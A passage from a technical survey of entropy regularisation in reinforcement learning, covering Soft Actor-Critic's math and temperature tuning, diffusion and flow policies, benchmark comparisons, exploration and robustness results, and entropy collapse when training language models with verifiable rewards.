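$$\ln\pi(a|s) = \ln\mathcal{N}(u;\mu,\sigma^2) - \sum_i\ln\big(1-\tanh^2(u_i)\big),$$

with one term in the sum for each action dimension. Around $u = 2$, tanh compresses a short interval to 7% of its length, so the density there rises about 14-fold.

Without the correction, the actor could increase the computed entropy indefinitely by raising $\sigma$. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 10$, the Gaussian has an entropy of 3.7 nats, but 84% of the squashed actions land within 0.04 of one of the two limits. The true entropy of the squashed distribution is −10.9 nats. A uniform distribution over the whole range has the highest possible entropy, $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats.

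SAC sampled its actions at random while learning, but the experimenters turned this randomness off for the 2018 evaluations. The agent instead took the mean action, which generally earned more reward than sampling.

### Why the entropy can be negative

Discrete entropy is never negative, and its zero point has a meaning: the choice is certain. For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral over the density, $h = -\int\pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)\,da$, which mathematicians call differential entropy. A density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive and the entropy negative. A one-dimensional Gaussian has

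$$h = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2) = 1.419+\ln\sigma.$$

This is zero at $\sigma = 0.242$ and −0.884 at $\sigma = 0.1$, and it falls towards minus infinity as the action becomes certain.

An entropy of zero has no special meaning for continuous actions, because the value depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying an action by $c$ adds $\ln c$ to its entropy. Expressing torque in millinewton-metres instead of newton-metres adds 6.9 nats per joint without changing how the robot moves.

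Such a shift adds the same amount to the objective at every step, which is harmless if all episodes have the same length. But if a fall ends the episode, the shift changes the value of each further step. At $\alpha = 0.2$, an entropy of −6 nats subtracts 1.2 from the objective per step, so an agent with no other reward would do better to fall over. If torques were measured in millinewton-metres, the entropy would be positive and the same agent would do better to stay up.

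### Tuning the temperature

Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature by ten, so a fixed temperature suits only tasks with a particular scale of reward. In January 2018, Haarnoja's group held the temperature at 1 and chose a multiplier for the rewards by hand: 5 for four of the six benchmark tasks, and 10 and 20 for the two humanoid tasks, equivalent to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. On Ant, when the rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. When they were too large, the agent learned quickly at first, but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck with a mediocre gait.

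The December version asks the designer for an amount of entropy instead. It maximises reward subject to a minimum average entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\pi(a_t|s_t)\big]\ge\bar{\mathcal{H}}\;\text{ for all } t.$$

The average runs over states, so the policy can be precise where precision matters and loose elsewhere. The temperature becomes a Lagrange multiplier, the price of violating the constraint. At each training step, the program adjusts it by a gradient step that reduces

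$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\ln\pi(a|s)-\alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\big].$$

The slope of $J$ is the current entropy minus the target. If the policy is too predictable, the slope is negative and $\alpha$ rises, which gives entropy more weight in the actor's objective. If the policy is more random than required, $\alpha$ falls.

The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for the six motors of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* lists this value in its settings without deriving it. An entropy of −1 nat per dimension corresponds to a uniform distribution over 18% of the range from −1 to 1, or to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.09. The target therefore corresponds to modest variation in the actions, and it makes sense only when they are scaled to the range from −1 to 1.

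A fixed temperature sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth. The designer can instead set a target for the policy's average entropy, which then determines the temperature. Since some deterministic policy always maximises reward, the entropy constraint normally binds, and the policy ends up about as random as the target requires. The update also pushes entropy down whenever it exceeds the target, so in practice the target works more like a set point than the minimum it is meant to be. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) adds a slack variable to make the target a real minimum, and this mainly raised the policy's entropy.

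### Results in 2018

The January paper tested SAC on six simulated bodies, from Hopper, a single leg with three action dimensions, to a humanoid with 21. It compared SAC mainly with PPO, soft Q-learning and two deterministic off-policy algorithms, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and its successor TD3. Each algorithm had five training runs per task. SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks, and it learned faster and reached higher final scores on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on Ant or the two humanoids. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with worse final results. In December, the automatically tuned temperature also worked well on all six tasks.

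The papers plot these results as learning curves and don't tabulate final scores. They compare whole algorithms that differ in several ways, so the results don't show whether the entropy term caused the gains.

In the December paper, the team also trained two physical robots without any simulation. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps. Because of hardware delays, the latest sensor readings alone did not make a Markov state, so the team included the previous five observations and actions. The reward favoured forward speed, measured by motion capture, and the team had to add penalties for pitching and for tucking the front legs under the body. Minitaur trained only on flat ground but afterwards managed a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and walked down steps. The paper attributes this robustness to entropy maximisation,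 but the team did not train a Minitaur without entropy for comparison.

The other robot, a three-fingered hand with nine joints, learned to turn a valve to a given position. Learning from camera images took 20 hours. Learning with the valve's position as a direct input took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO in earlier work on the same task.

### Policies with several ways of acting

A Gaussian policy has only one peak, which matters when there are two equally good actions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, and the Boltzmann distribution has two peaks at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian that matches one peak has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from this distribution. The divergence rises to 3.6 nats for a Gaussian centred between the peaks with a standard deviation of 0.5, because it puts a lot of probability on driving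 into the obstacle. The SAC actor will therefore pick one side, even though the objective would reward it for using both.

Diffusion and flow policies can represent both sides. They turn random noise into an action, usually through a series of small steps that a neural network controls. Drawing an action is easy, but the SAC losses also include $\ln\pi(a|s)$, which is hard to compute because many noise sequences may lead to the same action, and the action's density is the sum over all of them.

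DIME, a diffusion method that Onur Celik and colleagues published in 2025, uses a lower bound on the entropy of the final action. This entropy equals that of the whole sequence of steps, which is easy to calculate because each step is Gaussian, minus the uncertainty that remains about the sequence once the action is known. The remaining uncertainty can be estimated with an approximate model of how actions lead back to noise. Errors in this model can only make the estimate too large, so subtracting it gives at most the true entropy.

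Ageev, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFlow*, calculate the density itself. Their policy moves an action from noise $a_0$ to the final $a_T$ in four steps,

$$a_k = a_{k-1}+\Delta t\,v(a_k,s,t_k),$$

where the network $v$ gives the direction of movement and $\Delta t = 1/4$. The unknown $a_k$ stands on both sides, so the program has to solve an equation to find it. In return, anyone who knows $a_k$ can calculate $a_{k-1}$ directly, so only one starting noise can lead to a given action. Each step then needs a density correction like the one for tanh. It adds $\ln|\det(I-\Delta t\,J_k)|$ to the log-density, where $J_k$ holds the derivatives of $v$ with respect to the action.

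Solving for $a_k$ also keeps large steps stable. Ageev and colleagues illustrate this with a fixed rule, $v = -8(x-0.8)$, that pulls a simulated robot arm towards a target. With two steps, the ordinary method evaluates $v$ at the old position and multiplies the distance from 0.8 by −3 at each step, so the error grows ninefold overall. DEFlow divides the distance by 5 at each step, so the error shrinks by a factor of 25. The arm reached the target in 1.7% of trials with the ordinary method and 97.8% with DEFlow.

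To test for variety, the group built a task with four equally good goals, each requiring a precise final docking action. The score is the expected share of goals an agent completes at least once in four attempts. An agent that always succeeds at the same goal scores 0.25, and one that picks a goal uniformly at random each time and never fails scores 0.684. DEFlow scored 0.67 and 0.66 in the two variants with a loose docking tolerance, and 0.59 and 0.55 in the two with a tight one. On average, this was about 10% better than the strongest competitor.

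Training took about three times as long as for SAC. The density formula is exact only if the program solves the equations exactly, but the program stops early to save time. On one manipulation task, PushWall, the typical error in the actor's gradient was 14%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies*, need only one step and use two sources of noise. The first, $e$, goes through a network and selects a way of acting. The second adds a Gaussian spread around the result, with standard deviations $\sigma_i$ that the network also chooses. Given $e$, the action is Gaussian, so its entropy is easy to calculate, and the total can only be higher:

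$$H(A) = H(A|e)+I(A;e)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\sum_{i=1}^d\ln\sigma_i\Big]+\tfrac d2\ln(2\pi e_0).$$

Here $I(A;e)$ is the information that the action carries about $e$, $d$ is the number of action dimensions and $e_0 \approx 2.718$ is Euler's number.

In the obstacle example, the bound is −0.88 nats and the true entropy is −0.19. The gap of 0.69 comes from the choice between left and right. A policy that always went left would have the same bound, so this term maintains variation around each way of acting but does not reward the agent for having several. In practice, the actor's loss includes a penalty only when the average of $\ln\sigma_i$ drops below −3, equivalent to a typical standard deviation of 0.05.

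The critics' target includes $\alpha\sum_i\ln\sigma_i$ but omits the constant term of the Gaussian entropy. In the standard Humanoid task, which has 17 action dimensions, this lowers the bonus by 4.8 per step at the default $\alpha$ of 0.2. Because falling ends the episode, this shift in the arbitrary zero of differential entropy changes the incentive to stay upright.

The one-step policy took 0.42 milliseconds to choose an action on Ant, compared with 4.68 for DIME's 16 steps and 0.13 for SAC. It also nearly always succeeded in four simulated mazes that gave a reward only at the goal. All methods in that comparison received a bonus for novelty, so the result doesn't rebut O'Donoghue and colleagues' criticism that entropy alone is a poor guide to exploration.

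### Returns over several steps

*SACn* (Łyskawa, Lewandowski and Wawrzyński, 2025) keeps the Gaussian actor and changes the critics' target. The target in standard SAC combines one recorded reward with the critics' estimate of the rest. *SACn* uses an $n$-step target, which adds up the rewards from $n$ consecutive recorded steps before including the critics' estimate. Errors in the critics therefore matter less, and information about distant rewards reaches earlier states faster.

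Old policies chose the recorded actions after the first one, but the current policy might act differently. SACn corrects for this with importance weights. For each later action, it divides the action's probability density under the current policy by the density when the agent took it, then multiplies these ratios together. Some ratios in ordinary SAC training were so large that they overflowed to infinity in 32-bit arithmetic. SACn therefore caps the weights at the 75th percentile of each batch and rescales them so that the largest is 1.

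SAC also estimates the entropy of each state from the log-density of a single sampled action, so noise accumulates when several of these estimates are summed. To reduce this noise, SACn averages over more samples per state as the sequence gets longer, for example seven for eight steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Over nine runs per task, SACn clearly beat SAC on three of five tasks. Its best scores were 10,808 against SAC's 9,439 on HalfCheetah, 5,606 against 4,442 on Walker2d (a pair of legs) and 354 against 315 on Swimmer. SACn brought no gain on Ant or Hopper, and did worse on Ant with $n = 4$. Łyskawa and colleagues tried five values of $n$, and the best one differed between tasks, so the top scores somewhat overstate SACn's advantage.

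### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

The newer algorithms keep most of SAC, including the replay buffer, the paired critics and some form of entropy term. Whether they outperform it on the standard tasks depends on who runs the comparison. These are mean returns after a million steps of training:

| Study | Algorithm | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
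| Wang and colleagues | SAC | 2,997 | 4,988 | 10,617 | 5,531 | 5,160 |
| | DIME | 2,568 | 6,448 | 13,464 | 7,104 | 11,814 |
| | Stochastic MeanFlow | 3,826 | 6,777 | 15,769 | 7,518 | 10,246 |
| Ageev and colleagues | SAC | 2,510 | 4,517 | 14,190 | 5,995 | 5,042 |
| | DIME | 2,485 | 4,866 | 13,476 | 5,975 | 4,981 |
| | DEFlow | 3,318 | 4,973 | 12,534 | 5,673 | 4,211 |
| Łyskawa and colleagues | SAC | 2,711 | 4,442 | 9,439 | 3,941 | – |
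| | SACn, $n = 16$ | 2,447 | 5,229 | 10,808 | 3,632 | – |

DIME's return on Humanoid was more than twice SAC's in the first study, but the two were level in the second. A likely reason is that DIME's critic in the first study learned a distribution of possible returns, while SAC's learned a single number. In the second study, Ageev and colleagues gave every algorithm critics of the same type and size. They also wrote their own implementations of all the methods, so the critic may not be the whole explanation.

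The first study's comparison favours its own method in one respect, because the Stochastic MeanFlow agent samples eight actions and takes the one its critic rates highest, which pushes its behaviour further towards reward than the policy alone would. With 32 candidates, returns could fall, plausibly because the agent then chose actions the critic had overrated. The comparison also favours the competitors, because for each competitor Wang and colleagues report the better of their own result and a comparable published one.

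In the second study, SAC had the highest total score over the five locomotion tasks, 32,253 against 31,783 for DIME and 30,709 for DEFlow. But the total adds up raw scores, and SAC's entire lead comes from HalfCheetah, where scores are largest. With three runs per task and wide variation between them, the results are too uncertain to rank the algorithms. They do suggest that a policy that can act in several ways gains little on locomotion tasks, where one good gait is enough. DEFlow learned fastest on four of the study's five manipulation tasks, but DEFlow and SAC had the same average final success rate, 47%. On inserting a peg, SAC succeeded 72% of the time and DEFlow 39%.

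The three SAC scores on HalfCheetah differ by up to 4,751 points, almost as much as Stochastic MeanFlow's 5,152-point lead over SAC in its own study. Ageev's group used critics with four layers of 512 units, and Łyskawa's used two layers of 256. On Swimmer, the discount factor may matter more than the algorithm. Stochastic MeanFlow scored 137 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the best result in its study, while plain SAC scored 315 at $\gamma = 0.999$ in the Łyskawa study.

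## What the entropy term does for an agent with a task

Comparing whole algorithms reveals little about the entropy term. Researchers credit the term with better exploration, easier optimisation and robustness to disturbances. These benefits have different mechanisms, and an agent can have one without the others.

### Exploration

An entropy bonus stops a policy from settling on one action before it has tried the alternatives. This helps most when a single unusual action leads to something better. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) includes a task in which a wall stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can clear the wall with one long step to the side, but it is rewarded for getting closer to the goal, so moving straight towards it also looks good. PPO, run without an entropy bonus, stopped in front of the wall, and its policy's standard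 deviation shrank until the agent no longer tried the way round. SAC found the way round. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but an entropy bonus directly counteracts this shrinking.

Random actions explore poorly when the reward is many steps away, because each action is chosen independently and later actions often undo earlier ones. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) studies an agent on a chain of five nodes. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of at least 0.8 move it right, so a uniformly random agent moves right one time in ten. Starting from the left end, it would need about 9,220 steps on average to reach the right end, and each further node would multiply that number by about nine. Even if the agent were equally likely to move left or right, it would need 10,100 steps on average to reach a node 100 places away.

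In principle, the critic could draw the agent towards unfamiliar states, where an untrained policy is still random and future entropy is therefore high. But the critic learns from transitions in the replay buffer, so the agent mostly has to reach such states by chance first. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, accept that entropy encourages exploration but consider it an unsatisfactory solution, because the randomness isn't guided by what the agent has yet to learn. O'Donoghue and colleagues used DeepSea to make the same criticism. Entropy thus helps an agent keep trying nearby alternatives but doesn't direct a long search.

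### Easier optimisation

An entropy bonus can help an agent learn even when the agent doesn't need more varied experience. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested this on a five-by-five gridworld with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. They calculated the exact gradient of the expected reward, so there was no sampling noise and nothing to explore. About 25% of random starting policies still ended up going for the lesser reward. When they added an entropy bonus and gradually removed it during training, that share fell to zero.

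The reason lies in how a softmax policy responds to gradients. Suppose there is one state, and the policy is a softmax of adjustable preferences $\theta(a)$. Mei and colleagues start from the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)} = \pi(a)\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An action with a probability of 0.001 gets a gradient of at most a thousandth of its advantage in reward. A nearly deterministic policy therefore hardly changes, even if it has settled on the wrong action. In the gridworld, Ahmed and colleagues found that the policy for the lesser reward lay in such a flat region, with a valley of poor policies between it and the better one. The entropy bonus made many directions lead uphill.

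Mei and colleagues illustrate the flatness with three actions that give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is close to the best policy after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the learner first shifts towards the second action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

They also prove how fast an agent can learn with exact gradients and a table of preferences. Without entropy, the shortfall in value after $t$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and no better rate is possible, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many updates. With a fixed temperature, the shortfall on the combined objective shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-Ct}$ for some constant $C$, so each further tenfold reduction takes the same number of updates. Entropy keeps the probability of every action above a fixed minimum, which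 prevents the gradients from vanishing too early.

However, the faster learner converges on a slightly different policy. In the example with three actions, the best policy at a temperature of 0.1 takes the second action 27% of the time and earns 0.973 instead of 1. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but weakens the guarantee. Mei and colleagues propose using the entropy term until the best action is the most probable, then removing it. Their bound on the length of the first stage contains the factor $e^{1/\alpha}$, which is about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1.

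Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots using a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, then turned the noise off for evaluation. On Hopper and Walker2d, noisier training led to final rewards two to eight times as high as with $\sigma = 0.1$. The best learning rate was ten times larger at $\sigma = 1$ than at $\sigma = 0.1$, because the curvature of the objective fluctuated less and larger steps were safe. On HalfCheetah, noise had little effect on the curvature, and all policies ended up with similar rewards. These experiments used no entropy bonus, so they support training with a noisy policy on some tasks, but not rewarding the agent for future entropy.

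### Robustness to disturbances

A policy that has learned several ways to do a task may still succeed when one of them stops working. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turn this intuition into theorems. The simpler one concerns changes in reward. An adversary looks at the policy and replaces the reward $r$ with a worse one, $\tilde r$, within a budget $\varepsilon$. For a single choice, the limit is

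$$\ln\sum_a\exp\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose two actions give rewards of 2 and 1, and the adversary's budget is 1. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can push its reward down to 1. If the agent chooses evenly, its expected reward is at least 1.19. The softmax policy at a temperature of 1 takes the first action 73% of the time and guarantees an expected reward of 1.31, the most any policy can guarantee. In general, the worst case equals the expected reward plus the entropy, minus the budget, so maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst case.

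The theorem about changed transition probabilities is weaker. It requires positive rewards, and the agent has to train on a pessimistic version of them,

$$\bar r(s,a) = \frac1T\ln r(s,a)+H(S'|s,a),$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. The second term is the transition entropy, which appears here because an adversary finds it harder to exploit an agent in places that are already unpredictable. The maximum-entropy objective with $\bar r$ then gives a lower bound on the agent's return, measured in the original reward, under the worst permitted change from $p$ to $\tilde p$. The adversary's budget limits the average over trajectories of

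$$\sum_t\ln\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a)}.$$

The adversary can use the budget to make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With discrete actions, the budget is at least $T$ times the average action entropy, so the guarantee for a more random policy covers a larger set of changes.

This set excludes any change that makes a previously possible transition impossible, because $\tilde p$ is then zero and the expression is infinite. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a new wall that blocks the agent's way. The theorem also assumes finite transition entropy, but in a deterministic simulator with continuous states this entropy is minus infinity. The link between action entropy and the size of the set holds for discrete actions, and even if it extended to continuous ones, the usual SAC target of −1 nat per action dimension would give no useful lower bound.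 Eysenbach and Levine themselves acknowledge that the agent isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on, that the pessimistic reward is hard to calculate without a model of the environment, and that they don't know how their set relates to those in standard robust control.

Their experiments showed more robustness than the theorem guarantees. They trained SAC and TD3, its deterministic counterpart, to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle on the usual route. TD3 almost always hit the obstacle, while SAC often went round it. In another test, an optimiser searched for the worst position of the hole in a peg-insertion task. Both the maximum-entropy agent and a standard one succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. When the experimenters moved the puck in the middle of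 an episode, only the agent with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. Low temperatures, which earn the most reward in the training environment, therefore provide little of this protection.

### Entropy in the critic and entropy in the actor

SAC uses entropy in two ways, which Yu and colleagues call the entropy reward and the entropy cost. The entropy reward is the future entropy that the critics' target adds to the value of an action. The entropy cost is the term in the actor's loss that discourages a concentrated choice in the current state. Only the entropy reward makes the agent seek out states where it can act randomly later.

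In the earlier choice between one action that gives a reward of 1 and three that give 0.5 each, the full maximum-entropy agent takes the three-action branch 65% of the time at a temperature of 1. Without the entropy reward, that branch is worth 0.5 however many actions it offers, and the agent takes it 38% of the time. A KL penalty with a uniform default policy gives the same 38%.

Yu and colleagues compared SAC with two variants. SACLite keeps the entropy cost but removes the entropy reward. SACZero keeps both but subtracts a running average from the entropy reward, so that it is zero on average. On the five-node chain, each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the right end, where the episode stops. At a temperature of 0.2, a uniformly random action adds an entropy reward of 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.14, so each step brings a net gain of 0.09 and the agent gets more reward by never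 finishing. With the temperature fixed, SAC made almost no progress, while SACLite and SACZero learned the task. With automatic tuning, SAC learned it too, but more slowly. When reaching the right end no longer stopped the episode, all three did equally well.

The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged walker, whose episodes end if it falls. After about a million steps of training with SAC, the walker sometimes did the splits and stayed there until the time limit, collecting entropy reward without moving forward. The temperature soon fell low enough to remove this incentive, but the policy took much longer to recover.

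Across 26 control tasks, with nine runs per task for each method, SACLite generally matched or beat SAC:

| Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | SAC much worse than SACLite on pushing and on picking up a box |
| Four Box2D tasks, including two walkers | SACLite consistently good |
| Four MuJoCo locomotion tasks | Little difference |
| Eight DeepMind control tasks | SACLite much better on three, about equal on five |
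| Six tasks with a safety constraint | SAC slower, and over the limit on two |

The robot-arm tasks don't end early, so a change in the incentive to finish can't explain those results. Yu and colleagues suggest that the critics have to track an entropy reward that keeps changing as the temperature falls, and that this reward can also obscure the task. SACZero largely removes the first problem. It matched SACLite on pushing but did worse on sliding a puck and picking up a box, so both problems seem to contribute.

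Yu and colleagues also repeated one of Eysenbach and Levine's robustness tests, in which an L-shaped obstacle appears only after training. SAC averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68, compared with a maximum of about 10.3 in the original environment. In this small test, SACLite was robust without any reward for future entropy.

These ablations suggest that entropy is useful mainly as a regulariser of each decision. An agent with a task usually loses nothing if it stops valuing future entropy, the part of the objective that Moreno-Bote's group keeps when it removes the task. Every variant included the entropy cost, so the experiments don't establish that it is indispensable. Yu and colleagues also found that less entropy could be worse, since lowering the initial temperature from 1 to 0.1 hurt SACLite on the harder walker and SACZero on car racing.

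### Tasks that need precise actions

Zhang and colleagues argue that the entropy reward does the most harm when success depends on precise actions at a few critical moments. In their constructed example, the agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent chooses a second number, which earns 1 if it is between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The reward-maximising agent goes to the good state.

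At a temperature of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the soft values of the two first choices are

$$Q_{\text{good}} = 0.99\ln\big(0.2e^{1}+1.8e^{-20}\big) = -0.603,$$

$$Q_{\text{bad}} = 0.99\ln\big(2e^{-1}\big) = -0.304.$$

The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act there with complete freedom. The exact softmax policy would still choose the good state 43% of the time. The SAC actor's policy has a single peak, which settled in the bad half of the range, so the agent almost always ended up with −1. PPO learned to go to the good state.

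The result in this example depends on the temperature. Restricting an action to a tenth of its range lowers entropy by $\ln 10$ = 2.30 nats compared with a free choice, and the good outcome's reward is 2 higher than the bad one's. The agent therefore prefers the good state at any temperature below about 0.87, including the common setting of 0.2. But the entropy losses add up over actions. If a quadrotor has to keep each of its four rotor speeds within a tenth of the range, it loses 9.2 nats per step, equivalent to 1.8 units of reward at a temperature of 0.2. With the reward function that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent would accept an extra tracking error of 0.37 distance units to avoid that loss.

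They also prove that such traps can be added to any MDP with continuous actions. The construction inserts an extra state between a chosen state and each of its successors. In the extra state, one interval of actions leads to the original successor, and another leads to a new terminal state. By adjusting the interval widths and the terminal rewards, a designer can make the maximum-entropy agent follow any policy at the chosen state without changing the reward-maximising policy. With traps everywhere, the maximum-entropy agent can be made to do as badly as the worst policy in the original problem. The earlier limit on lost reward, $\alpha\ln n/(1-\gamma)$, doesn't rule this out because it assumes a finite number of actions. The proof doesn't establish how often real tasks contain such traps.

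SAC did worse than PPO on three simulated tasks: steering a vehicle at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC learned well on a simplified quadrotor when it controlled only thrust and pitch. It always failed when it had to set all four rotor speeds, while PPO could succeed. SAC did better than PPO on Hopper, on the wall task and on balancing a two-link arm.

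A comparison between SAC and PPO can't isolate the entropy term, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a second pair of critics without the entropy reward. Their variant, AdaEnt, uses these plain critics in states where their values differ greatly from the soft ones. In effect, it switches to SACLite's critic where entropy might mislead. These are the mean returns and standard deviations, with higher values better:

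| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, $\alpha = 0.2$ | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, tuned $\alpha$ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC with AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

AdaEnt improved both algorithms on both precision tasks, although the SAC results for the vehicle vary too much between runs to be convincing on their own. Tuning the temperature helped with the vehicle but not with the quadrotor. A single temperature gives entropy the same weight in every state, whereas AdaEnt can leave out future entropy in just the states where it conflicts with the task.

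On Hopper, the same distortion was useful. At one point in training, the entropy reward made the robot lean further forward than its current skill justified, and this risky movement developed into a better gait. Zhang and colleagues conclude that entropy misleads the agent in both cases, and that the environment determines whether the agent can recover and benefit from it.

### Token entropy in language models

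A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 entries. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks the answers. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable.

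Without countermeasures, the average entropy per token collapses. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

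Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between validation performance $R$ and token entropy $H$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. If a model starts at 0.6 nats, for example, it has already made 87% of the possible gain by the time it reaches 0.1.

This curve describes runs without entropy control, in which entropy falls and performance rises during training. It doesn't establish that one causes the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes conflicting findings and treats the causal question as open. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes some low-entropy runs that were usefully concentrating on better answers, and one run that kept its entropy but whose accuracy zigzagged.

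The cause of the collapse itself is clearer. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the preferences of a softmax policy, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\Delta\theta(a)\big).$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the preference for the more likely token by 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.306 nats. Raising the preference for the less likely one by the same amount instead increases it to 0.345. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, because the tokens that earned a high advantage were usually ones the model already favoured. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that their estimate is distorted because it treats different states as equivalent. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026)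 nevertheless gives a similar explanation for GRPO. Although the advantages in a group average zero, entropy still tends to fall because the model is overconfident in its successful answers.

Part of the collapse comes from the algorithm. PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far one round of updates can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A successful token at 80% can then rise to 96%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even if the rewards are random. Adjusting the two limits prevented collapse in mathematics training and improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

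The loss of entropy has other drawbacks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured the distance between several answers to the same prompt and found that they became more alike in meaning and style.

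### Why a plain entropy bonus often fails

Cui and colleagues found simple entropy bonuses ineffective, although this kind of regulariser works for robots. *DyJR* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 29.7% on six benchmarks with a standard bonus and 29.8% without it. The comparison used one setting, without a search for the best one.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, blames the enormous number of possible responses and the rarity of good ones. Suppose that ten of 100,000 tokens are sensible continuations and the model chooses evenly among them, for an entropy of 2.30 nats. Spreading 1% of the probability evenly over the other 99,990 tokens adds only 0.15 nats, but it reduces the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains only sensible tokens to about 1 in 23,000. A robot can often correct a slightly wrong torque at the next step, but a language model has to continue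 from text that still contains the senseless token.

Shen's method, AEnt, therefore calculates entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically. It consistently outperformed the baselines in mathematical reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a limited entropy term to the advantage and blocks the gradient through it. Training then reinforces uncertain tokens in the model's answers but doesn't directly push the model towards uncertainty. Entropy is a plausible signal here, since words that link the steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", consistently had higher entropy.

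Cui and colleagues act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation of an open-source training library, the approach beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 for a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the larger model gained 15.0 points on the 2024 edition and 14.6 on the 2025 edition. But in one run in *What Broke & Why*, Clip-Cov brought an early gain before the length of the answers collapsed.

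### Varied tokens and varied answers

Even a bonus that kept token entropy high would not necessarily produce different solutions. A model could always solve a problem by the same method but choose evenly between two synonyms at 20 places in a 200-token answer. Its answers would have 13.9 nats of entropy in total, or 0.069 per token. Another model could choose evenly between two methods at the first token and then always write the same text for each method. Its answers would have 0.693 nats, or 0.0035 per token, even though only this model explores different methods.

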